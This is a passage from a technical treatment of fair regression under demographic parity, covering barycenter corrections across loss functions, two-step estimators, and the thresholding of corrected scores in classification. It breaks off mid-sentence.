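The California income study by Wang and colleagues shows how little enforcing parity can reduce accuracy. It used data on 207,019 adults from the 2018 American Community Survey and a gradient-boosting model that predicted log income from nine features, such as education, occupation and working hours. Race was not one of the features, but the correction used it to rank people within their groups.

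The average gap between predictions for White and non-White adults at the same rank within their groups was 0.187 on the log scale, or roughly 20% of income. The uncorrected model explained 58.2% of the variance in log income. A correction that achieved exact parity on the data used to fit it removed more than 90% of the gap on new data and lowered the explained variance by only 0.78 percentage points.

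With the allowed distance at about 48% of its original value, the W₁ and W₂ limits each recovered about 61% of the lost accuracy. The formula predicts about 73% for the W₂ limit. Part of the difference arises because converting predictions into estimated ranks and back adds some error even when it hardly changes the distributions, and the uncorrected model skips this step. Judging by the accuracy figures, the conversion accounts for about a tenth of the total loss. Without it, the recovered share would be about 69%.

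A second analysis compared White, Black and Asian adults. Exact parity on the fitting data reduced the largest W₂ distance between any two groups from 0.279 to 0.082 on new data, and lowered the explained variance by about one percentage point. The largest distance was always between Black and Asian adults, so comparing each minority only with the White majority, about three quarters of the sample, would have missed it. Both analyses used a single random split of the data, so they don't show how much the results would vary across splits.

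Generali Lince and colleagues tested their algorithm, FAUST, on three data sets with linear regression as the base model and averaged the results over ten random splits. The table shows the effect of aiming for exact parity when the model has access to group membership.

| Prediction (sensitive attribute) | Rise in squared error | Share of W₂ distance left | Share of KS distance left |
|---|---|---|---|
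| Age in US census records (gender) | 1% | 6% | 10% |
| Law students' first-year grades (race) | 3% | 11% | 13% |
| Violent crime in US communities (race) | 64% | 13% | 17% |

The rise on the crime data is almost the same as in 2020, although the base model and group definitions were different. The rise on the law school data is 3% instead of 39%, which supports the conclusion that most of the earlier rise was not due to parity. The formula gives a similar result. The original W₂ distance between White and non-White students was about 0.03, so U is about 0.13 × 0.03², or 0.0001. That is roughly 1% of the squared error of predicting the same grade for everyone, and the measured 3% varied by about two percentage points between splits.

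Parity added little error in the census, law school and California data because the groups' predictions differed little compared with the models' existing errors. In the crime data, the groups differed greatly and the base model was accurate, so parity removed much of what the model had learned. An organization can estimate how much parity would increase its model's squared error before correcting any predictions, by computing p₁p₂W₂² from the base model's predictions and comparing it with the model's current squared error.

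### When the recorded outcomes are biased

Every drop in accuracy reported so far is measured against recorded outcomes. If market salaries reflect discrimination, as Chzhen and colleagues allow, part of the measured drop occurs because the corrected predictions don't reproduce that discrimination.

Suppose that discrimination lowers every A member's salary by 12, so that A's salaries run from 20 to 40 instead of 32 to 52. The uncorrected predictions match the recorded salaries apart from noise, but measured against the salaries people would have had without discrimination, they add 144 to the squared error in A, or 36 on average over the population. The full correction adds only 27.3 on that measure, so it is more accurate than the original model, even though it adds 81.25 when measured against the recorded salaries. Moving halfway adds 11.3, less than the full correction, which also removes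 the part of the gap that discrimination did not cause.

If discrimination instead accounted for only 5 of the gap, the uncorrected predictions would add 6.3, moving halfway would add 7.8, and the full correction would add 50. The best amount of correction therefore depends on how much of the gap is due to discrimination, which can't be determined from the recorded salaries.

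## Where squared loss enters the argument and what other losses change

The fairness bounds of Chzhen and colleagues hold under any loss, so the choice of loss affects only accuracy. The proof that the barycenter is the best common distribution assumes squared loss, but many models use other losses. A lender estimating the probability of default usually trains its model with cross-entropy, a hospital predicting visit counts may use a Poisson loss, and a firm whose salary data contain a few extreme values may prefer absolute loss. The barycenter correction remains optimal for cross-entropy and Poisson loss, but not for absolute loss.

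### Four uses of squared loss

The proof relies on squared loss for four things:

1. The outcomes drop out. A predictor's expected loss is a fixed amount, which no prediction can change, plus a cost that depends only on the original and the new prediction.
2. That cost is the squared distance between the two predictions.
3. Moving a group to a common distribution costs least when its members keep their order.
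4. At each rank, the shared value with the lowest total cost is the weighted mean of the groups' values.

Under absolute loss, |y − q|, the increase in expected loss from changing a prediction depends on the noise in the outcome. Suppose a person's salary has a mean and median of 30, and we raise the prediction from 30 to 40. Expected squared loss rises by 100 however much the salary varies. Expected absolute loss rises by 10 if the salary is always exactly 30, but by only about 2 if the salary is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20, because the higher prediction is closer to many of the possible salaries.

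### The induced cost

Feng and colleagues extend the proof by working with the expected loss directly. Call a person's best unconstrained prediction their score, x. The score is an average under squared loss and a median under absolute loss. The induced cost is the expected loss of predicting q for somebody with that score:

C(x, q) = E[L(q, Y) | score = x].

Under squared loss, C(x, q) is (x − q)² plus the variance of the outcome. For any loss, a fair predictor's expected loss is the average of C over all pairs of old and new predictions. Finding the best fair predictor is again a transport problem, with C in place of squared distance.

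Keeping the order within each group is cheapest if the mixed second derivative of the cost is negative:

∂²C/∂x∂q < 0.

In other words, a small increase in the prediction q adds less to the cost (or saves more) for a person with a higher score. To see why this is enough, take two scores a < b and two new predictions c < d. The crossed pairing sends a to d and b to c, and it costs more than the ordered pairing by

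C(a, d) + C(b, c) − C(a, c) − C(b, d).

This equals minus the integral of the mixed derivative over the rectangle a ≤ x ≤ b, c ≤ q ≤ d, so it is positive. Under squared loss the mixed derivative is −2 everywhere, which gives the saving of 2(b − a)(d − c) found in the earlier uncrossing argument.

Wang and colleagues call this the Spence–Mirrlees condition. *An econometrician's guide to optimal transport* (2026) uses a weaker version, in which the mixed derivative may also be zero. Keeping the order is then still optimal, but another pairing may be equally good. The weaker version covers every convex function of the difference x − q, including |x − q|ᵖ for any p ≥ 1.

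The condition can fail for a loss that stops growing. Suppose that outcomes have almost no noise and that the loss is the absolute error, capped at 10. Two people with scores of 20 and 30 must receive the values 30 and 40. Keeping their order moves each by 10, for a total loss of 20. Leaving the second person at 30 and moving the first to 40 gives a total loss of only 10, because the loss on the 20-point move is capped at 10. Under such a loss, the most accurate fair rule can reverse the order of people within a group.

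When the condition holds, only the shared value at each rank is left to choose. For two groups with shares p₁ and p₂ and scores Q₁(u) and Q₂(u) at rank u, the best shared value is the q that minimizes

p₁C(Q₁(u), q) + p₂C(Q₂(u), q).

We can solve this separately at every rank. Both groups' scores rise with rank, and by the same condition, a higher score lowers the loss of a higher prediction relative to that of a lower one. The best q therefore never falls as rank rises, so the solutions form a valid quantile function.

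Feng and colleagues remark that the weighted cost is the expected loss of predicting q for a person drawn at random from everybody at rank u. In the salary example, the pool at rank 1/2 has the same group shares as the population, with 25% from group A, who score 30, and 75% from group B, who score 50. The best shared value is the prediction we would make for somebody from this pool if we knew their rank but not their group. The pool contains only people at one rank, unlike the pooled distribution of the whole population.

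### Losses that target the average

The average outcome in a pool is the weighted mean of the groups' average outcomes. Any loss whose best prediction is the average therefore gives this weighted mean at every rank, which is the barycenter.

There are many such losses. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, reviews a result of Savage from 1971: under mild conditions, the average is always the best prediction exactly when the loss has the form

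L(q, y) = φ(y) − φ(q) − φ′(q)(y − q),

where φ is a convex function. This is the height of φ above its tangent line at q, measured at the point y. Such a loss is called a Bregman divergence. Choosing φ(y) = y² gives squared loss. As Delong and Wüthrich (2026), in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, point out, deviance losses also have this form. Statisticians use these to fit models such as Poisson regression.

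We can check the four steps of the proof for the whole family. In the formula for L, the only term that contains both the outcome and the prediction is −φ′(q)y, which is linear in y. Taking expectations replaces y in that term by the average outcome x, so

C(x, q) = (a term without q) − φ(q) − φ′(q)(x − q).

The spread of the outcomes affects only the term without q, so it doesn't affect the choice of q, as under squared loss. The mixed derivative is −φ″(q), which is negative wherever φ curves upward, so preserving the order minimizes the total loss. Summing the groups' losses, weighted by their shares, replaces x with the weighted mean x̄. The derivative with respect to q is then φ″(q)(q − x̄), which is negative below x̄ and positive above it, so x̄ is the shared value that minimizes the loss.

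Cross-entropy belongs to this family. For an outcome y that is 0 or 1 and a predicted probability q, it is −y log q − (1 − y) log(1 − q), which is large when a confident prediction is wrong. Its mixed derivative is −1/(q(1 − q)). Feng and colleagues obtain the weighted mean of the groups' probabilities, which agrees with earlier work on classification by Gaucher, Schreuder and Chzhen (2023).

A single correction is thus optimal for the whole family. Delong and Wüthrich use the term "forecast dominance" for a predictor that does at least as well as its rivals under every Bregman divergence. They show that the usual way to achieve it for calibrated predictors requires a condition that real data rarely meet. Among predictors that satisfy parity, however, the barycenter correction of the regression function f* dominates all others. An organization that wants accurate averages can therefore use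 the same correction without choosing among these losses.

The increase in loss from imposing parity still depends on which loss is used. Up to a constant factor, squared loss is the only member of the family that depends on the prediction error y − q alone. For two equally large groups, replacing predictions of 2 and 8 by 5 adds 9 to the average squared loss, and so does replacing 92 and 98 by 95. Under the Poisson loss, these changes add about 0.96 and 0.05, because it penalizes a difference of 6 much more between small counts than between large ones. The formula U = p₁p₂W₂² and the rule that moving predictions halfway adds a quarter of the full increase in loss hold only for squared loss.

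### Averaging on the right scale

Poisson regression predicts counts, such as insurance claims or hospital visits. A Poisson distribution has one parameter, the rate, which is also its average. Suppose that two equally large groups have rates of 2 and 8 at some rank. The Poisson loss is q − y log q, leaving out terms that do not depend on q. The average count in the pool is 5, so the expected loss is

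q − 5 log q,

which is smallest at q = 5.

Poisson models usually compute the logarithm of the rate, and software may return predictions in that form, so users can easily apply the barycenter formula to log rates by accident. The formula then averages log 2 and log 8 to get log 4, and everybody at this rank receives a rate of 4 instead of 5. Parity still holds, but the expected loss is higher, at −2.93 instead of −3.05. Compared with leaving the two rates alone, a shared rate of 5 adds 0.96 to the loss and a shared rate of 4 adds 1.08, which is about 12% more. The rate of 4 also predicts 20% too few events, so an insurer that based its premiums on it would not collect enough to cover the claims.

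Feng and colleagues give a formula that avoids this mistake for generalized linear models, a class that includes Poisson and logistic regression. If m(x) is the average outcome for a person with score x, the shared score q at rank u satisfies

m(q) = p₁m(Q₁(u)) + p₂m(Q₂(u)).

We convert each group's score to an average outcome, take the weighted mean, and convert the result back. (For some models in the class, the formula averages a function of the outcome rather than the outcome itself.)

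Logistic regression raises the same issue because its scores are log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p. If two equally large groups have probabilities of 2% and 50%, the best shared value is 26%, but averaging the log-odds gives 12.5%. The error is smaller when the probabilities are closer together. For 20% and 50%, the best shared value is 35%, and averaging the log-odds gives 33%.

Averaging logarithms is correct if the loss measures errors on the log scale. In their California income study, Wang and colleagues predicted log income, so the correction preserved average log income. Under such a correction, two equally large groups with predicted incomes of $20,000 and $80,000 would both be predicted to earn $40,000, instead of their $50,000 average. An organization that cares about total dollars should convert the predictions to average dollar incomes before correcting them. Undoing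 the logarithm is not enough, because average income depends on how much incomes vary as well as on average log income.

### Absolute loss and the Wasserstein-1 barycenter

The best prediction under absolute loss is the median, which a few extreme outcomes hardly affect. Although squared loss leads to the Wasserstein-2 barycenter, absolute loss does not necessarily lead to the Wasserstein-1 barycenter, which minimizes the weighted sum of Wasserstein-1 distances to the groups' prediction distributions.

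*Wasserstein medians* (Carlier, Chenchene and Eichinger, 2023) studies this alternative barycenter. For predictions on a line, we can build one by taking a weighted median of the groups' values at each rank. With two groups of unequal size, the result is the larger group's distribution. In the salary example, everybody would receive a value from B's original distribution, so the shared value at rank 1/2 would be 50, whereas the squared-loss barycenter gives 45. The Wasserstein-1 barycenter minimizes the average distance that predictions move. At rank 1/2 that average is 5, because a quarter of the predictions move by 20 and the rest don't change, compared with 7.5 under the squared-loss barycenter.

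But absolute loss compares predictions with outcomes, not with earlier predictions. The pool at rank 1/2 contains A members whose salaries vary around 30 and B members whose salaries vary around 50, and the best shared value is the median of all these salaries. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ in both groups, the value q solves

0.25·Φ((q − 30)/σ) + 0.75·Φ((q − 50)/σ) = 1/2,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Feng and colleagues note that a median of this kind generally has no closed formula, but a computer can find it easily. The table gives the solution for three noise levels and compares the expected absolute loss of each candidate.

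| Standard deviation of noise | Best shared value | Loss at best value | Loss at 45 (squared-loss barycenter) | Loss at 50 (Wasserstein-1 barycenter) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47.8 | 7.73 | 8.13 | 7.99 |
| 10 | 46.2 | 10.57 | 10.61 | 11.03 |
| 20 | 45.3 | 17.40 | 17.40 | 17.80 |

With a standard deviation of 5, nearly all of A's salaries lie below nearly all of B's, so the median of the pool is 47.8, with about a third of B's salaries below it. With a standard deviation of 20, the two groups' salaries overlap heavily, and the median is close to the average.

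The induced cost C explains this pattern. With the same noise in both groups, C depends only on the difference between the score and the prediction, and its curvature at any difference is twice the noise density there. When the noise is wide, C is nearly a parabola over the relevant range, so the answer approaches the weighted mean. As the noise narrows, C approaches the absolute distance and the answer approaches 50. The Wasserstein-1 barycenter is therefore exactly right only if the scores predict outcomes perfectly. Absolute loss on its own meets only the weaker version of the condition for keeping the order within groups. C meets the stronger version wherever the noise density is positive, because its mixed derivative is the negative of its curvature, or minus twice that density.

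Changing the distance therefore does not by itself make the barycenter optimal for the corresponding loss. At the two higher noise levels, the Wasserstein-1 barycenter has a larger absolute loss than the ordinary barycenter. It can still be the right choice for another purpose. Oneto and Chiappa recommend it for classification because it changes the fewest decisions on average over all thresholds. This criterion measures how far scores move, not their errors against outcomes.

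The shape of the noise matters as well as its spread. With a standard deviation of 5, the best shared value is 47.1 for noise spread evenly over an interval, 47.8 for normal noise, and 48.6 for Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Under squared loss, the best shared value is 45 in all three cases if 30 and 50 are also the average salaries.

The two approaches also respond differently to changes in group sizes. If B's share falls from 51% to 49%, the Wasserstein-1 barycenter jumps from B's distribution to A's, and the shared value at rank 1/2 drops from 50 to 30. With normal noise of standard deviation 5, the value that minimizes absolute loss falls only from about 40.9 to 39.1. If an organization uses the Wasserstein-1 barycenter for two groups of similar size, a few people joining or leaving could change everybody's predictions.

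Some other losses also have the median as their target. Gneiting describes a family of them, which includes |log y − log q| for positive outcomes. For a given pool of outcomes, the best shared value under every loss in this family is the pool's median. Working with logarithms therefore does no harm when the target is a median, provided that we find the median of the pooled outcomes and do not average the scores.

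Quantile regression predicts a chosen percentile by minimizing pinball loss, a tilted version of absolute loss. Suppose a firm wants the salary that a person has only a 10% chance of exceeding. With normal noise and a standard deviation of 5, this is 36.4 for an A member at rank 1/2 and 56.4 for a B member at the same rank. The weighted mean of these two values is 51.4, but 29% of the people at this rank would earn more than that. The 90th percentile for everyone at this rank, 55.6, minimizes pinball loss. The 10% chance holds only for the two groups combined, since about 13% of the B members and almost none of the A members exceed 55.6.

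### When one score is not enough

The induced cost C(x, q) makes sense only if the score x determines the expected loss of every prediction. Feng and colleagues make the stronger assumption, which they call mild, that the distribution of a person's outcome depends on their features and group only through their score.

In some models, the score determines the whole distribution of the outcome. This is always true for yes-or-no outcomes, where the score is the probability of "yes", and for Poisson models, where it is the rate. It is also true when the outcome equals the score plus noise with the same distribution for everyone. The noise can grow with the score, as long as people with the same score have the same noise distribution.

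The assumption is unnecessary for losses that are minimized in expectation by the average outcome. Wang and colleagues make this point for squared loss, and the derivation for Bregman divergences extends it to all of them, because the terms that involve q depend on the outcome only through its average.

Absolute loss does need it, and noise that differs by group violates it. Suppose A's salaries have a median of 30 and a standard deviation of 5, and B's have a median of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. The median of the pool is then 41.6. If we swap the two standard deviations, it is 48.6. Both values fall outside the range of 45.3 to 47.8 that we get when the groups share a standard deviation between 5 and 20. We therefore can't work out the pool's median from the groups' medians alone.

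If the noise differs only between groups, we can repair the method by giving each group its own induced cost. Each group keeps its order, and the shared value still minimizes the weighted total. Differences within a group are harder to handle. Suppose two members of A each have a median salary of 30, but one earns a fixed wage with a standard deviation of 5, and the other works on commission with a standard deviation of 20. One must receive a prediction of 40 and the other 50. The total expected absolute loss is about 33.4 if the person on commission receives 50, and 37.9 if the person on the fixed wage does, because moving a prediction away from the median adds less expected loss when the salary varies more.

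A rule that uses only the medians cannot distinguish these two people, so it cannot find the assignment with the lower loss. The best fair rule might place the person on commission above a colleague with a fixed wage and a slightly higher median. Keeping the order of the scores would then still produce parity, but it would no longer be optimal. Under squared loss, both assignments add the same amount of loss, 10² + 20² = 500, as long as each person's average salary is also 30. Feng and colleagues describe the difficulty with medians as an open problem for models in which both the level and the spread of the outcome depend on a person's features and group.

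### When the induced cost is unknown

To apply the rule for the shared value, we need to know how C changes with q. Feng and colleagues distinguish cases where there is a formula for C as a function of q from cases where there is not. There is always a formula for losses that target the average. For other losses, we can calculate C if we assume a full distribution for the outcome, such as normal noise with a known standard deviation. Then we need only estimate the groups' shares and quantile functions and solve for the best value at each rank.

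However, a model often estimates only a median or another percentile of the distribution. A median of 30 is compatible with any amount of noise, so the model's output does not determine the best shared value. Huber loss, which is squared for small errors and linear for large ones, has the same problem.

In the salary example, assuming the wrong spread for the noise can raise the expected absolute loss much more than assuming the wrong shape. Suppose the true noise is Laplace with a standard deviation of 5, and we wrongly assume normal noise with the same standard deviation. We would choose 47.8 instead of 48.6, which adds less than 0.04 to the expected absolute loss. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 5 but we assume a standard deviation of 20, we would choose 45.3 instead of 47.8, which adds about 0.32.

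The alternative is to learn the shared values from recorded outcomes. Feng and colleagues do this by fitting a single increasing function of within-group rank to the outcomes of all groups together. Wang and colleagues suggest a similar approach for approximate parity, though their proof of convergence covers only a known cost. Either way, the correction loses a practical advantage it has under squared loss, where unlabeled records are enough to fit the whole correction to a trained model. Under absolute loss with unknown noise, unlabeled records can still help to estimate ranks, but learning which value to assign to each rank requires records with outcomes.

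## Fair quantile, robust and count regression in practice

A quantile model's output does not determine its induced cost, so the best common distribution has to be estimated from recorded outcomes. Feng and colleagues give an estimator that works with any loss whose best fair rule preserves the order of predictions within each group.

### The two-step estimator

An analyst first trains a separate model for each group with the chosen loss, using any standard method. The analyst then runs these models on a second set of labeled records and converts each prediction to its rank within the group.

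The second step puts all the groups' records together and fits one function from rank to prediction. Among nondecreasing functions Q, it chooses the one with the smallest total loss on the recorded outcomes,

Σᵢ L(Q(uᵢ), yᵢ),

where uᵢ is person i's rank and yᵢ their outcome. A new person receives the value of this function at their within-group rank. The procedure is the same for any number of groups.

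One way to fit the function is isotonic regression, which requires only that Q never decrease. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm computes the fit by merging neighbors that are in the wrong order. The table shows five people from such a sample, who may belong to any of the groups.

| Rank | Outcome | Fit under squared loss | Fit under absolute loss | Fit for the 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
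| 0.1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 50 | 39 | 35 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 35 | 39 | 35 | 50 |
| 0.7 | 32 | 39 | 35 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The algorithm starts by predicting each person's own outcome. The 35 at rank 0.5 is below the 50 at rank 0.3, so the algorithm pools these two people and gives them the best single prediction, which is 42.5 under squared loss. The next outcome, 32, is below 42.5, so that person joins the pool and the prediction becomes 39. The last outcome is above 39, so the algorithm stops. Under absolute loss, the pool's prediction is its median, 35, and under pinball loss for the 75th percentile it is 50. Poisson loss would give 39 again, because the mean also minimizes it.

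The result is a step function that gives everyone in a pool the same prediction. Its lowest and highest steps can depend on very few people, as they do here. In Poisson regression on the log scale, if the lowest pool contains only zero counts, its prediction is minus infinity, which Feng and colleagues replace with the smallest finite estimate.

A smoother option is to build Q from I-splines, which are curves that rise from 0 to 1 as the rank goes from 0 to 1. Q is then a constant plus a weighted sum of these curves, and nonnegative weights keep it from decreasing.

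### What the second step needs

Unlike the barycenter correction, the second step needs recorded outcomes, and a lender has these only for the applicants it approved. If approved applicants repay more often than rejected applicants of the same rank, the fitted function will overestimate how likely new applicants are to repay.

The mix of groups in the labeled records also matters because it sets the groups' weights. If half the records come from a group that is a quarter of the population, the analyst has to reweight the records.

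The advantage is that the method uses the first-step models only to rank people. If a model's predictions are all 10% too low, the ranks don't change and the second step removes the error, whereas the barycenter correction would keep it. It also doesn't matter whether a Poisson model returns rates or their logarithms, which are easy to mix up when using the barycenter formula.

Fairness still depends only on the ranks. When the same nondecreasing function maps every group's ranks to predictions, the KS distance between the predictions can't exceed the KS distance between the ranks. The earlier argument about estimated ranks therefore applies here, provided the rank sample is separate from the training data and the models do not produce ties.

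### How fast it learns, and for which losses

Suppose that the best common quantile function has k bounded derivatives, where k is at least 2. Let r be the error of the first-step models and n the number of records in the second step. Feng and colleagues prove that the root-mean-square distance between the fitted predictor and the best fair one is at most on the order of the larger of

(r√(log n))ᵃ and n^(−a/2), where a = (2k + 1)/(2k + 3).

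With k = 2, a is 5/7. Halving the second term then takes about seven times as much data, while halving an error that shrinks like 1/√n takes four times as much. The first term shrinks more slowly than the error of the first-step models, so making those models ten times as accurate reduces the term by a factor of only about five.

The proof assumes that the loss has bounded first and second derivatives with respect to the prediction. This excludes absolute loss and pinball loss, which have a kink where the prediction equals the outcome. For these two losses, Feng and colleagues show only that the error eventually approaches zero, under a condition on how quickly the expected loss rises away from its minimum. Squared loss and Poisson loss meet the assumption only if outcomes have an upper limit, and cross-entropy only if predictions stay away from 0 and 1. Huber loss fits the assumption best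 because its slope is bounded and never changes abruptly.

The theorem also assumes that the fitted function is smooth, so it covers suitable splines but not the step functions that isotonic regression produces. Its assumptions exclude common distributions with unbounded tails, such as the normal.

### Three experiments

Feng and colleagues tested the estimator with three losses, and in all three experiments they used the same training records for both steps to get the most out of limited data. Their theory requires separate records. Models usually fit their training records too closely, so the ranks of those records follow the outcomes better than new people's ranks will, and the second step fits too steep a function. In an extreme case, a linear model with 97 features can match the outcomes of up to 98 records exactly, and the ranks are then the ranks of the outcomes. Any harm from this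 should show up in the reported results, because Feng and colleagues measured loss and fairness on separate test data.

**Pinball loss.** The first experiment predicted the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of violent crime in 1,994 US communities from 97 features. The four groups were based on each community's predominant race. Over 100 random 80/20 train-test splits, the two-step estimator had a low KS distance and a lower pinball loss than the method from *Conformalized Fairness via Quantile Regression* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2022).

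Feng and colleagues give two reasons for this result. Their method minimizes pinball loss directly, and it estimates one common function, whereas the competing method must estimate a separate quantile function for each group, which is unreliable when groups are small. The experiment does not show how much each difference contributed.

The way Feng and colleagues tuned the splines may have reduced accuracy somewhat. They tried 110 combinations of degree and number of knots, kept the 10% with the lowest KS distances, and then chose the one with the lowest loss. Every strictly increasing function of the same ranks has the same KS distance, so this filter can favor curves with flat stretches over more accurate ones.

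**Poisson loss.** The second experiment used data on 12,766 people from the Health and Retirement Survey, a long-running US study of aging. The models predicted how many daily activities a person needs help with, from 26 features such as age, net worth and years of education. The two groups were people with a spouse or partner and people without one. Across 100 splits of the data, Feng and colleagues found that their method balanced accuracy and fairness better than ordinary Poisson regression.

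The experiment doesn't include a comparison with the barycenter correction applied to predicted rates, which is also optimal under Poisson loss and needs no outcomes. It therefore doesn't show whether the second step is worth the extra data it requires.

**Huber loss.** The third experiment used simulated data with heavy-tailed noise, whose standard deviation was 2 with probability 0.9 and 30 otherwise. The Huber loss was quadratic for errors smaller than about 13 and linear for larger ones. Two equally likely groups differed by a constant, either 1 or 5. Each of the 200 repetitions used 500 training records and 10,000 test records.

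The estimator reduced unfairness whether the groups differed by 1 or by 5, and it lost more accuracy when they differed by 5, which agrees with the theory. The exact scores have a standard deviation of about 4.6, so the original KS distance is about 0.09 for a difference of 1 and 0.41 for a difference of 5. Exact parity should raise the expected Huber loss by about 0.5% and 11%, respectively.

However, this design can't show an advantage of choosing the common distribution by Huber loss. The groups are the same size and have the same symmetric noise, so the best shared value at each rank is the midpoint between the groups' values, just as under squared loss. Groups of unequal size would have been a better test.

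### Averaging percentile estimates

Liu and colleagues start with an ordinary quantile regression and find the fair predictor closest to it in squared distance. This amounts to applying the barycenter formula to the estimated percentiles. Feng and colleagues point out that the result does not generally minimize pinball loss. In the earlier salary example, where the noise had a standard deviation of 5, 29% of people at rank 1/2 would earn more than the averaged 90th percentile.

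Liu and colleagues partly repair this with conformal prediction, which uses recorded outcomes to adjust a prediction interval until it covers a chosen share of them. They correct a lower and an upper percentile, measure how far outcomes in held-out records fall outside the interval between them, and then move both ends outward by the same constant for everyone. Because the constant doesn't depend on the group, each end still has the same distribution in every group.

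Adding a single constant can correct the average coverage but not the coverage at each rank. In the salary example, adding about 4.4 to every corrected 90th percentile lowers the overall share of people above their percentile to 10%, but the share is about 4% at the lowest rank and 19% at the highest, because the groups are further apart at the top. Minimizing pinball loss would give 10% at every rank.

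Liu and colleagues tested 90% intervals on four data sets, using 200 random splits of each. The table shows their results for random forests. The KS distances measure how much the distribution of each interval endpoint differs between groups.

| Prediction (sensitive attribute) | Average length before | Average length after | KS of lower end | KS of upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law students' grades (gender) | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.20 → 0.02 | 0.15 → 0.02 |
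| Violent crime in US communities (race) | 1.15 | 1.54 | 0.64 → 0.12 | 0.59 → 0.12 |
| Use of medical services (race) | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.19 → 0.02 | 0.30 → 0.03 |
| Salaries (race) | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.29 → 0.05 | 0.28 → 0.04 |

Enforcing parity made the intervals 34% longer on the crime data, where the groups differ most, and hardly changed them elsewhere. Coverage averaged over everyone stayed close to 90% on all the datasets, but it may be lower for one group.

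Liu and colleagues' proofs have gaps. They rank predictions for new people against predictions for the training records, and their parity proof assumes the two sets are interchangeable. This assumption fails if the model overfits. They also rank the held-out records against one another instead of against the training records, so the coverage guarantee is only approximate.

One of their side results is hard to explain. With linear models on the crime data, leaving out both the tie-breaking noise and a smoothing step raised the KS distances from about 0.12 to between 0.36 and 0.40. Smoothing changes only the common function, so omitting it can't widen the gap between ranks, and linear models rarely produce ties. The runs may have differed in some other way.

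### Turning regression into classification

Agarwal and colleagues' method enforces parity during training. It extends *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018), which handles yes-or-no decisions, to numerical predictions by treating each one as a set of many yes-or-no decisions.

The method first scales outcomes and predictions from 0 to 1 and places a grid of thresholds on that range. With 40 thresholds, a prediction of 0.3 counts as "yes, at least this high" at the first 12 and "no" at the other 28. The loss of a prediction is the loss at the bottom of the scale plus the change in loss at each threshold the prediction crosses. Each pair of person and threshold becomes a classification case with its own loss, so 1,000 people produce 40,000 cases. Faster versions keep one record per person and give each an adjusted target, but they are heuristics.

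Parity requires each group's share of "yes" answers to be close to the overall share at every threshold. The algorithm penalizes each gap between a group's share and the overall share, trains a model, raises the penalties on gaps that are too large, and repeats. The final predictor picks one of the trained models at random each time, so the same person can receive different predictions.

This approach works for any loss that does not change too steeply, including pinball loss, and can produce a model that predicts without knowing a person's group. If losses also range from 0 to 1, rounding to 40 thresholds adds at most 0.025 to the average loss. That limit is as large as some of the squared errors in the 2020 benchmarks, but the actual increase is usually much smaller. A finer grid lowers the limit but adds constraints and computation. In theory, the number of training rounds can grow roughly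 with the square of the sample size.

Agarwal and colleagues ran experiments only with squared and logistic loss. Liu and colleagues adapted the method to pinball loss and found it sensitive to the size of the grid and the allowed gap. In their comparison, their own method had the smallest KS distances and a mean absolute error equal to or slightly above that of the alternatives. But absolute error is a poor measure for upper and lower percentiles, because it is lowest for predictions near the median. Comparing the methods by pinball loss would better show which one estimates the percentiles more accurately.

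### Gradient steps when the induced cost is known

When the induced cost has a formula, as in Poisson and logistic regression, the correction can again work without outcomes. Under exact parity, solving for the best shared value at each rank is enough. Wang and colleagues provide an algorithm that also handles limits on the distance between groups. It stores each group's predictions at a grid of ranks and repeats two steps. First it shifts every value in the direction that lowers its expected loss. Then it makes the smallest change that puts the values back in order, inside the permitted range and within the fairness limit. Dykstra's method finds this change through many small corrections, one constraint at a time.

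In the earlier Poisson example, two equally large groups have rates of 2 and 8 at some rank, and the model works with log rates. Under exact parity, the first projection averages the two log rates, giving a shared rate of 4. There, the slope of the expected loss is 4 − 2 = 2 for the first group and 4 − 8 = −4 for the second. With a step size of 0.1, the first group's log rate falls by 0.2 and the second's rises by 0.4. Averaging them again gives a rate of about 4.42. The next two rounds give 4.68 and 4.83, and the values approach 5, the correct answer.

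Wang and colleagues prove that the squared error of the estimated quantile functions shrinks at the rate of the base model's squared error plus 1/n, so the correction does not slow learning, unlike in Feng and colleagues' bound. The proof assumes a known, strongly convex cost function and scores whose density lies between two positive constants. It covers the exact solution but not the version computed on a grid of ranks.

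When the costs are unknown, Wang and colleagues replace the expected loss at each grid rank with the loss on one recorded outcome per group. This can leave data unused. In their simulation with three groups and a grid of 100 ranks, the algorithm used 300 of the 900 outcomes available for fitting the correction. Feng and colleagues' second step would have used all 900, but it can only impose exact parity.

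## Classification: thresholding the corrected score, and more than two classes

When a lender approves or rejects loans, changing an applicant's score affects the error rate only if the score crosses the cutoff. Scores of 0.51 and 0.99 lead to the same approval, although squared loss and cross-entropy treat them differently. *Fair learning with Wasserstein barycenters for non-decomposable performance measures* (Gaucher, Schreuder and Chzhen, 2023) proves that the barycenter correction for squared loss is still optimal for error rate. If we apply it to the probability scores and answer "yes" when the corrected score is at least 1/2, no other classifier with equal selection rates makes fewer errors.

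### The thresholding theorem

If we code "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, the regression function f*(x, s) is the probability of "yes" for a person with features x in group s. Without a fairness constraint, the most accurate classifier answers yes when f*(x, s) ≥ 1/2. Under demographic parity, the most accurate classifier answers yes when

g*(x, s) ≥ 1/2,

where g* is the barycenter correction of f*.

Suppose we rescale the salary example to probabilities. Group A is 25% of people, with probabilities spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.4, and group B is 75%, with probabilities spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7. Without a constraint, the classifier selects half of B and nobody from A. The barycenter runs from 0.275 to 0.625, and 35.7% of it lies above 1/2, so the fair classifier selects the top 35.7% of each group. This puts the cutoff on the original probabilities at about 0.329 for A and 0.557 for B.

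We can see why this is best by comparing the two answers for a person whose probability of "yes" is p. Answering yes is wrong with probability 1 − p, and answering no is wrong with probability p, so a yes saves 2p − 1 errors on average. This is negative when p is below 1/2. A classifier that selects a given share of a group therefore makes the fewest errors by selecting the members with the highest probabilities. Parity makes the share the same in every group, so the only remaining choice is the within-group rank u at which selection starts.

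Lowering that rank slightly adds people from every group, in proportion to the groups' sizes. The average saving per added person is

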